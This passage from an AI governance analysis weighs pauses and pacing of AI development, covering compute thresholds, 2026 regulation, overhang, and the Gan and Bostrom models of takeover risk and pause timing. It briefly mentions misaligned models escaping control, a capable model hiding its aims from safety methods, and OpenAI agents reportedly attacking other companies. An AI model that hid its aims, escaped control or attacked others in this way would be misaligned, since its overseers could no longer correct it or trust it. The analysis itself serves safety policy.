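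IFP's form of pacing would move compute and staff from automated research to customers and safety, but only when there is a specific reason to do so. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for them. Past that threshold, companies would get incentives to move the compute and staff. The safety work could include defences outside the company, such as protection against engineered viruses.

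IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies moving these resources. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, to write guidelines now so that the government has a plan if research suddenly accelerates. It says even "paced" research might improve AI much faster than research does today. The plan would mostly lengthen the late part of the takeoff period, because it would have no effect until automation became dangerous.

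A threshold could also help people who disagree about the future agree on a rule, because anyone who thinks AI will never rapidly improve itself should expect the rule never to apply. But the plan leaves the hardest choices to CAISI, including where to set the threshold and how strong the incentives should be. Until CAISI decides, nobody can say what an inspector would measure or how many months the plan would gain.

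Both IFP's plan and the 70% customer share rely on companies' commercial interest in keeping existing systems in use. A company that loses research compute gets more capacity to sell while demand exceeds supply, so the rules cost it less than leaving chips idle would. But the extra revenue can also pay for more chips, and under a share rule some of those chips will go to research.

### Why training-compute thresholds wear out

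Lawmakers have usually decided which models a rule covers by the amount of compute used to train them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that they use compute because developers can't train a model without it and can estimate the amount in advance, and inspectors can check it afterwards. It adds that most university researchers and small companies fall below the threshold, so they don't have to prove that they are harmless.

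President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic" risk, which places extra duties on its developer.

Better methods erode these thresholds. The article cites research finding that they halve the compute needed for a given ability about every nine months, so that:

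compute needed after t months = compute needed today × 2^(−t/9)

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both of those thresholds. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the rules would then cover more and more companies. If they left the thresholds alone, the rules would no longer cover some models as capable as the ones they were written for.

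The count also depends on what regulators include. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out later training, such as rewarding the model for correct answers, which has driven much recent progress. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold to identify which models regulators should examine more closely, and updating it regularly. A fixed cap on training compute would only partly slow frontier development, because models trained just below it would keep improving.

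### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in force in the United States or the EU limits how fast a company may improve its models. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

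All these developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

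The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about security and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

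Restricting sales in Europe could slow a company by reducing its revenue. But the Act does not limit research compute or the use of AI to do research, so it does not restrict how fast a company that meets its safety duties can develop AI.

In the United States, binding rules come mainly from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California's law also lets the state fine a company for breaking its own plan. If a plan promised to stop training at some level of danger, the state could in theory enforce that promise, but companies write the plans themselves and can change them.

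These laws cover models that companies use only internally, but IFP notes that they require no specific disclosures about automated research. Neither California's law nor New York's would have made OpenAI disclose its agents' attacks on other companies.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside review and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. The bill had not had a hearing by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its Democratic sponsor is now reworking it to include audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The revised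 bill would give regulators information they would need to set a speed limit on AI development, but it wouldn't impose one.

The White House has gone further than the law. In June 2026 Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, said the White House seemed to be reviewing and approving each new model (Kantrowitz, 2026, *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier*). It had also put export controls on Anthropic's latest model. These measures delay releases, but companies can still use the models for research.

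Delays still cost developers money. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointing out that companies earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. Long enough delays could therefore slow development by leaving companies with less to spend on the next model.

### Could the US government act in time?

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose pacing today with little preparation. One reader of its post replied that no existing law allows this. The government might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law didn't authorise the president's tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. It might also try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to increase factory production,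 and using it to restrict data centres would be just as novel.

A new law could take years to pass and enforce. The reader noted that Congress took about 15 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial collapse, and about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed. An agency would then need money and staff, and typically another one to two years to write its rules. The reader estimated four to six years in total, which would put enforcement well after mid-2028, when Daniel Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder.

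Others answered that Congress can act within days in an emergency, and that the executive had already told Anthropic and OpenAI what to do without a clear legal basis. The first answer is stronger, since Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. As for the second, companies sometimes give in to pressure, but one that stood to lose most of its research compute would have good reason to sue.

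A short emergency law could order a pause or set a percentage, but it couldn't create a group of competent risk assessors, so work on the risk cap needs to start first. A reader who accepted much of the legal objection suggested drafting the bill now so that it is ready when the next serious incident makes Congress willing to act. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on a contested bill, and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

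Samuel Hammond, an economist whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests using a different part of the Defense Production Act, Section 708, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. AI companies could use such an agreement to share safety information, pay for outside evaluations and delay development together. This avoids using a law meant to support production to restrict it, but it works only if the leading companies agree.

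### Who could abuse the rules?

A government with the power to slow every AI company could also use it to punish one it dislikes. The risk cap is the easiest rule to abuse this way, since a biased risk estimate is hard to tell from an unbiased one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and notes that compute shares are safer, because they apply equally to every frontier company and a breach is easier to prove. This is a good reason to start with rules that limit something countable, even if they slow the wrong part of the takeoff period.

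Several readers of the post distrusted any government with such power. Amodei tries to address this worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes letting the government block the release of dangerous models. He would limit the power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes these worse, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism. But the informal reviews of 2026 suggest that officials already have wide discretion when there are no clear rules. A law with narrow grounds for action and a right of appeal could reduce that discretion.

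Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI's proposals also give some grounds for suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposals give much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or choose assessors.

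One reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That threshold protects start-ups, but it doesn't stop the largest companies from gaining on each other.

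How much of its advantage the leading company keeps depends more on the design of the limit. Under a share rule, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps ten times as much research compute. Under Calero's cap, both could reach the same maximum, so the leader would lose some of its advantage. That makes it harder to dismiss his cap as favoring incumbents, but the cap would also bring more companies close to the frontier, where each could cause an accident. Neither rule would bind foreign rivals, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from following American ones.

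David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects more broadly that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but some of those industries move slowly. Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to speed it up. A delay that long for each new model would far exceed the extra year or two he has asked for at the frontier.

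## How much of a delay survives after restraint ends

If a company stops improving its models for a year, its later models probably won't all arrive a year late. While it waits, it can collect chips and ideas that help it move faster once it starts again. AI policy researchers call this build-up an overhang, and the bigger it is, the less of the delay survives.

### What builds up during a pause

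Most of the discussion is about chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* imagines a five-year worldwide ban on improving AI. Chipmakers keep improving their products during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and AI improves extremely fast for a while. A pause on training doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how companies use chips, not how many they buy. In the pause the AI Futures Project suggests, companies could use new chips to serve customers until the pause ended, then move them to research.

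Improvements in methods can also build up during a pause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, each chip would do eight times as much after a two-year pause. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and they would have less compute for experiments. But a limit on only the largest training runs would still let researchers test ideas on small models. If companies kept the results unpublished, regulators couldn't tell how much methods had improved.

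A company could also finish a model just before a pause and hold it back for testing or a government review. Releasing it later wouldn't advance the frontier, which includes unreleased models, but the public would see a sudden jump in capabilities. Carlsmith worries that overhangs could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress.

### A one-year pause, step by step

Gan's growth formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a delay survives. In his example, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed.

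Suppose a company reaches the Automated Coder and stops capability research for 12 months, but keeps adding chips. It then goes back to spending half its compute on research.

1. Its compute doubles twice during the pause, so it restarts with four times as much.
2. The square root of four is two, so research restarts at twice its original speed.
3. The whole climb takes as much research as the company could have done in 31.7 months with its original compute. Growing compute fits this into 18 months at full speed.
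4. Starting twice as fast, with compute still growing, the company does the same research in about 11.2 months.
5. The final milestone therefore arrives after 23.2 months, which is 5.2 months late.

Better models also speed up research, but a model of a given ability helps equally with or without the pause, so this doesn't change the comparison. The same calculation works for a pause of any length, p months:

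months late = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(p/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(18/12)]

For p = 12 this gives 5.2, the same figure Gan reports. Earlier milestones are delayed by more than this, because the company has had less time to catch up.

| Part of the climb to top-expert-dominating AI | Months at full speed | Months after the pause | Months late at the end of this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
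| Second quarter | 4.1 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

The pause makes the takeoff period longer overall, but all the extra time comes at the beginning. The company then spends less time at every later level. For example, it spends about three weeks in the last quarter instead of a month.

A larger share of the delay survives after a longer pause. A six-month pause makes the final milestone only 2.4 months late, while a three-year pause makes it 21.6 months late. Catching up can never recover more than 18 months, because reaching the milestone would have taken only that long without a pause.

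These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If compute doubled only once a year, 7.6 months of the one-year delay would survive. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, only two months would survive, because the company would have longer to catch up. Gan's formula also leaves out methods that accumulate during the pause. If these made each chip twice as useful for research when work resumed, the 5.2 months that survive under the original assumptions would shrink to about 2.6.

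### Would chips and methods keep improving?

A pause might also reduce the resources needed to catch up afterward. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in 2023, argues that companies would invest less in chips, factories, research and supporting software, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in order, so parts of it could take nearly as long after a pause as they would have without one.

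A reader disagreed and calculated how much more compute developers might, in effect, have after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. An equal improvement in methods would raise the gain to 4,096-fold, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000-fold. The essay's author replied that this assumes chipmakers and AI companies would carry on as if there were no pause. Other readers answered that demand for existing models would keep chip factories busy.

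The readers' argument is stronger for a pause of about a year, because AI companies are already short of chips and TSMC has largely settled its output for the next two years. But a three-year pause would give companies time to cancel orders, and they might struggle to justify ever larger budgets without better models to sell. The figure of 32,000 is therefore probably much too high.

AI Impacts searched for other technologies that caught up quickly after being held back, and found no good example. Land speed records came close, but the faster progress didn't last. In the discussion below *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a reader suggested warships, because the great powers limited their navies by treaty between the world wars and the United States then built ships very quickly. By the reader's count, its aircraft carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second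 World War. The author looked for tonnage data to check this but found none accurate even to within a factor of two. Another reader pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Since countries have rarely paused an important technology and then resumed it, the lack of examples doesn't show that AI would be slow to catch up.

Governments could also limit chips directly. If a company's compute didn't grow during the pause in Gan's example, the whole 12-month delay would survive. If compute doubled once during the pause instead of twice, 8.4 months would survive. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan for an international agreement would restrict how fast countries add compute, with governments auctioning permits.

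The AI Futures Project compares unused chips to "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed, so its plan would let countries destroy each other's data centres if that happened. The group considers this less important for a pause in one country, which it expects to last a year or so at most. Unlike a training pause, limiting chips would leave customers with less compute for existing AI.

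### Does catching up make a pause dangerous?

Whether a shorter delay is more dangerous depends partly on whether the danger comes from having powerful AI or from developing it.

State hazard is danger that accrues for each month spent with systems of a given ability. A misaligned model, for example, has more chances to escape control in two months than in one. Step hazard is danger that accrues for each advance to a more capable system, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan combines them, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control:

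chance of catastrophe per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. If companies learn nothing about safety, a slower but steady climb increases the total danger, because they take the same steps but spend more months at each level.

A company that pauses early waits a year with a relatively safe model, then moves faster, because of the overhang, through the capability levels where each month is most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing, but a pause that starts late enough raises that chance.

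That result depends on Gan's assumption that a step is equally dangerous however fast a company takes it. Many people who worry about overhangs think faster steps are more dangerous, because a company in a hurry has less time to test each model before building the next. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, the same pause would raise the risk from 75% to about 78%, with Gan's other numbers unchanged and still no safety progress. The overhang has a small effect on risk in both cases, but nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

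*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* warns that catching up after a pause would give safety researchers less time with the newest models, and society less time to get used to them. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that this is a net loss only if companies use up the overhang much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. In Gan's example, that progress takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so researchers lose nearly seven months with steadily improving models but gain a year with the Automated Coder. This is worthwhile if what they learn from that model still applies to its successors.

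In Gan's scenario, safety research matters much more than the overhang. A month of safety research at its usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. If a company moves its capability research compute to safety during the pause, it learns about twice as fast and removes about 89% of that danger after a year.

In Gan's results for one-year pauses, the risk of catastrophe is about 20% if the company spends the pause on safety and then returns to research at full strength. The risk is 15% if it instead restarts slowly enough to follow its original path, and still about 63% if all the compute goes to customers during the pause. The three pauses start at somewhat different dates, so the comparison isn't perfect. But in these results, giving all the compute to customers raises the risk far more than catching up quickly does.

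### Restarting slowly

Instead of using its new chips to catch up after a year's pause, the company can follow its original path exactly a year late by giving capability research one eighth of its compute rather than one half. Gan calls this a replay. All 12 months of the delay survive, and the company never develops AI faster than it would have without the pause. The replay also frees three eighths of the company's compute for safety or customers.

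A government could enforce something similar by limiting research after the pause. Suppose the AI Futures Project's share rule then restricted capability research to 5% of compute once the year was over. The final milestone would arrive about 17.5 months late by Gan's formula, compared with five months if the pause simply ended. The delay would be about 13 months if published safety research also helped capabilities as much as the group assumes.

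Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would have regulators approve each new stage of development separately, using standards they can adjust as they learn more or as rivals catch up. Companies would then use up an overhang in stages, with a safety check before each one.

This works only if some rules outlast the pause. If a pause ends because a government changes its mind or an agreement breaks down, companies have a strong incentive to put their new chips straight into research. Waiting also makes a breakdown more abrupt. In Gan's model of two countries, a two-year pause cuts the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to under six.

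### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A government may want to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any milestone so long that a rival overtakes. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no milestone may be more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so safety research has to halve that hazard nearly six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the company would need at least 17.2 months. That is 57% of the 30 months available, which are the 18-month climb plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay within both the hazard ceiling and the permitted delay.

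Gan shows that one policy can keep them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Under this policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then replays its original path with one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as he assumes, he can't say whether another policy would work.

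At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the chance falls to 2%. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received. The five-year loss is small only because Gan expects services to be worth far more in the later years.

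A version that gives up less value spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then allocates about 39% of compute to customers during the replay. It loses 4.1% of the five-year value and also leaves a risk of 8%. But it keeps the risk below the ceiling only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

### How much rests on judgment

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan infers it from risk figures that the AI Futures Project offered only as an example, in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk and good regulation lowers it to about 40%. He treats the regulation as a 12-month pause during which compute stands still, then calculates how productive safety research must be to lower the risk that much. The 8% figure therefore depends largely on the group's judgment about what regulation could achieve. The 18-month takeoff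 and the year's lead over a rival are also the group's judgments.

Gan chose other numbers himself, including the square root in his growth formula, the tenfold rise in research productivity and the equal split between state and step hazard. He tested how some changes affect the policy that begins with a year of safety research:

| Assumption | How productive safety research must be, relative to Gan's estimate |
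|---|---|
| Original scenario | 69% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve | 64% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 59%, but customers lose 43% of five-year value |
| Half of early safety knowledge stops being useful by the end | 107% |
| Full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75% | 69%, if regulators lower the ceiling to match |

The most damaging change is the loss of early safety knowledge. If half of what researchers learn from the Automated Coder no longer applies to top-expert-dominating AI, the policy fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Such a loss is plausible because a more capable model may be able to hide its aims in ways earlier models couldn't. A government considering a pause should therefore want evidence that safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

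Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rules. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that gives customers nothing for 30 months, since a company with no revenue couldn't keep buying chips at that rate unless investors or the government paid for them. The version with the shorter wait would bring in revenue after 7.5 months, but it leaves no room for error in estimating how well safety research works.

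## Whether to slow down now or at human level

The value of a one-year slowdown depends on how well safety researchers can use the extra time, and that will change as AI improves. A government that can win support for only one slowdown has to choose between slowing down now, while people still direct most AI research, and waiting until AI does most jobs as well as skilled people.

### The case for waiting

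The main argument for waiting is that human-level AI could do much of the safety research itself. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too scarce and slow, and that a slowdown should be used mainly for research by AI. Waiting would also give researchers something closer to the system they fear. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) predicts a "safety windfall" once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines loosely. They could then test the actual system in confinement, look for ways it fails and change it, instead of guessing from weaker models.

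A later decision can also draw on better evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, AGI's initial risk of catastrophe is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five. Even so, in a scenario where AGI is five years away, basing the launch date on test results lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average wait after AGI from 1.5 to 3 years. In another scenario, developers who use the tests launch two years sooner on average, at slightly higher risk.

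The AI Futures Project wants most of any extra time to come late, for similar reasons and because it thinks moving too fast is most dangerous then.

Someone who wants the main pause to come late can still support slowing down now. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) supported slowing down immediately and slowing down even more later, but thought the most important pause would come just before a model that could make humans obsolete. Her post was about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4, and appeared on Planned Obsolescence, the blog she shared with Ajeya Cotra.

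Piper thought existing models were already good enough for useful safety work. But she worried that the pause might affect only OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and that OpenAI might then respond with a larger training run. She valued an early pause mostly as preparation for recognising the dangerous moment and stopping for as long as necessary. Her worry about OpenAI applies less now that several companies compete at the frontier.

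### Why a later pause may be harder

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts that developers would stop once AI reached human level. AI that can do most jobs will be enormously profitable, so companies will lobby harder against a pause. A company that planned to stop on its own would have to accept a sure loss to avoid a disaster that might not happen, perhaps knowing that a rival would carry on. Dickens doesn't expect companies to judge the risk rationally under that pressure.

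He also points out that AI able to speed up safety research can speed up capability research too, probably by more, because success in capability research is easier to measure. Secret research would then be harder to catch, since one person in a garage with the latest model might do what once took a team of PhDs. That is an exaggeration for frontier AI, which still needs data centres full of chips. But automation could let a secret project run with ten people instead of a thousand, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers and weaken one of the cheaper ways to catch cheating.

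Finally, Dickens thinks cheap AI labour could change society so much that a plan made today would no longer work. He acknowledges, however, that people already dislike AI, and that if it takes their jobs, their anger could outweigh the profits that discourage a pause. This would help only if widespread job losses came before the most dangerous systems, which might not happen if AI automates AI research before most other work.

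An early pause also has political risks. Bostrom warns that people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Even an ignored call for a pause could discredit those who made it if no catastrophe follows.

The two sides may want much the same thing from governments today. Dickens notes that AI may already have reached human level by the time governments are ready to pause, so people who want to stop at human level need governments to draft rules and train auditors now, just as people who want to stop sooner do.

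### When a pause removes the most danger

Gan compares different start dates for a 12-month pause, but only within the takeoff period. His earliest pause begins at the Automated Coder milestone, so we can't use his results to decide whether to pause in 2026.

Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. An early pause still lowers the total risk, because the company waits with a fairly safe model and then uses its extra compute to move faster past the more dangerous ones. If the pause starts later, the company holds a more dangerous model while it waits, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 adds more risk than it avoids.

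This cut-off of about month 13 applies only under certain assumptions. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the cut-off moves to month 30. If compute stops growing during the pause and afterwards, a pause in which researchers learn nothing raises the risk no matter when it starts. The result also assumes that catching up quickly doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

If safety research works, a pause can still help a few months later than that. Gan first sets compute growth aside and values time like this:

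value of one more month = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger from a month with the current model

He measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the takeoff period. His full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386. At the Automated Coder, a month of research at the usual share of compute adds 0.086 of safety knowledge, and the current model adds about 0.002 of danger. The month therefore reduces total danger by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, roughly 8%.

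By month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous that using it for another month adds as much risk as the new knowledge removes. The break-even date is month 16.7 if the company moves its capability research compute to safety, and month 14.8 if it uses all its compute to serve customers.

Slowing down earlier is therefore better in Gan's main scenario, but two changes to that scenario favour waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from early models may not apply to later ones. The table shows the risk of catastrophe if the company pauses for 12 months, moves its capability research compute to safety during the pause, and then follows its original path a year late.

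| Assumption about safety research | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at the Automated Coder | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and all knowledge stays useful | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Becomes three times as productive | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge stops being useful by the end | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Both changes | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Even with both changes, waiting nine months improves the result by only three percentage points. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start moves to month 26, and waiting until then gains about six points. Starting too early therefore gives up little benefit in this model, while starting a few months too late can make the pause harmful. A company that can't tell exactly where it is in the takeoff should start too early rather than risk starting too late.

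Bostrom's multi-phase analysis is more favourable to a late pause because it assumes a much larger windfall. Before AGI, safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then slows down. Almost half the risk is removed in those first 1.3 years, which would take more than 12 years at 5% a year.

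Suppose AGI is five years away, safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then, and launching AGI today would carry a 20% risk. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is then about nine months once AGI exists. It rises to 1.3 years if today's risk is 50% and 2.2 years if it is 80%. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan at a risk of 20% or 50% would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress to AGI followed by a pause before launch.

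Bostrom and Gan also model the danger from AI differently. In Bostrom's model, nearly all of it comes when developers launch a system, so they can study the finished system in relative safety before launch. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists, even if nobody improves it. Bostrom also tests a version in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, doubling the ordinary death rate. The recommended pause then falls from nine months to under four months at a 20% risk, and from 2.2 years to 1.3 years at 80%.

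Gan looks only at the risk of catastrophe from AI. Bostrom also counts the people who die of other causes during the wait, which is why he would hurry through the years before AGI. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would have no reason to skip five years in which safety work was still making progress, unless other threats to humanity were growing.

### How long a delay is worth having

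About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone was below 97%:

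(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't show that people should hurry, because they could also wait until the risk was lower. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for people alive now:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
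| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, while very slow progress often makes waiting pointless. The best launch date also differs between people. Old or ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young, healthy people, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

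The delays in the table are short partly because of how Bostrom models death. His model implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to this level:

risk at launch = (d − e) ÷ (d + s)

Here d is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, e is the rate after it, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months.

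But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most people alive now are far from old age. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the launch level to about 6% and makes the best delay 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even on Bostrom's own ethical terms, the case for a long delay is stronger than his table suggests.

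Carlsmith uses the 0.75% figure to estimate when another year of delay is worthwhile. He adds a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

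Gan's model suggests that a year's pause could meet this test even if safety research is unproductive. Suppose the full-speed risk were only 5% and safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. By his formula, pausing for a year at the Automated Coder and moving capability research compute to safety would still cut the risk by about 0.9 percentage points.

Carlsmith's test also counts against some supporters of a pause. If the remaining risk is 1% or less, or safety research has stalled, another year of delay may do more harm than it prevents. He therefore warns against requiring a formal proof that AI is safe before development resumes.

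### How much future generations count

The usual ethical case for delay is that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs years of lost medical progress. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, and Carlsmith considers this a glaring moral omission.

Critics of the usual case reply that, unlike an asteroid strike, an AI takeover might kill or disempower humanity and still lead to a lasting civilisation, built by the AI systems. If those systems were conscious, their lives might matter as much as ours, so someone who wants to maximise wellbeing, whoever has it, would need a further reason to prefer a human future. On this view, the clearest victims of a takeover are the people alive at the time, who also lose most from delay.

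Defenders of delay answer that nobody has shown an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. It might contain no conscious beings, or pursue goals that people would find worthless. Defenders can also value humanity's survival for its own sake. The critics are right that this is an ethical choice, and it greatly affects how long a delay is worth having.

Carlsmith's figures show how large. Let w be the weight on humanity's long-term survival, with the rest of the weight on the survival of people alive now. A year of waiting then costs:

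w × 0.1 + (1 − w) × 0.75 percentage points

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 5% risk, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.45, and so on. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the next year's reduction in risk outweighs the harm from the delay.

| Weight on humanity's long-term survival | Cost of a year's wait, in percentage points | Years worth waiting | Risk at launch |
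|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 | 5% |
| Half | 0.425 | 2 | 4.1% |
| Nine tenths | 0.165 | 11 | 1.6% |
| All | 0.1 | 16 | 0.9% |

People who agree on every fact in this example could therefore disagree about whether to launch at once or wait 16 years. The longer waits also make sense only if other risks to humanity stay low. Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. If that raised these other risks from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, even someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival should wait just one year.

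The weight someone gives to humanity's long-term survival matters much less when the risk is high and safety research works quickly. If launching today carried a 50% risk and each year of safety work halved it, someone who counted only people alive now should wait six years, and someone who counted only humanity's long-term survival should wait eight. Both could therefore support the same slowdown for the first six years.

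## Rival countries and how long an agreement can hold

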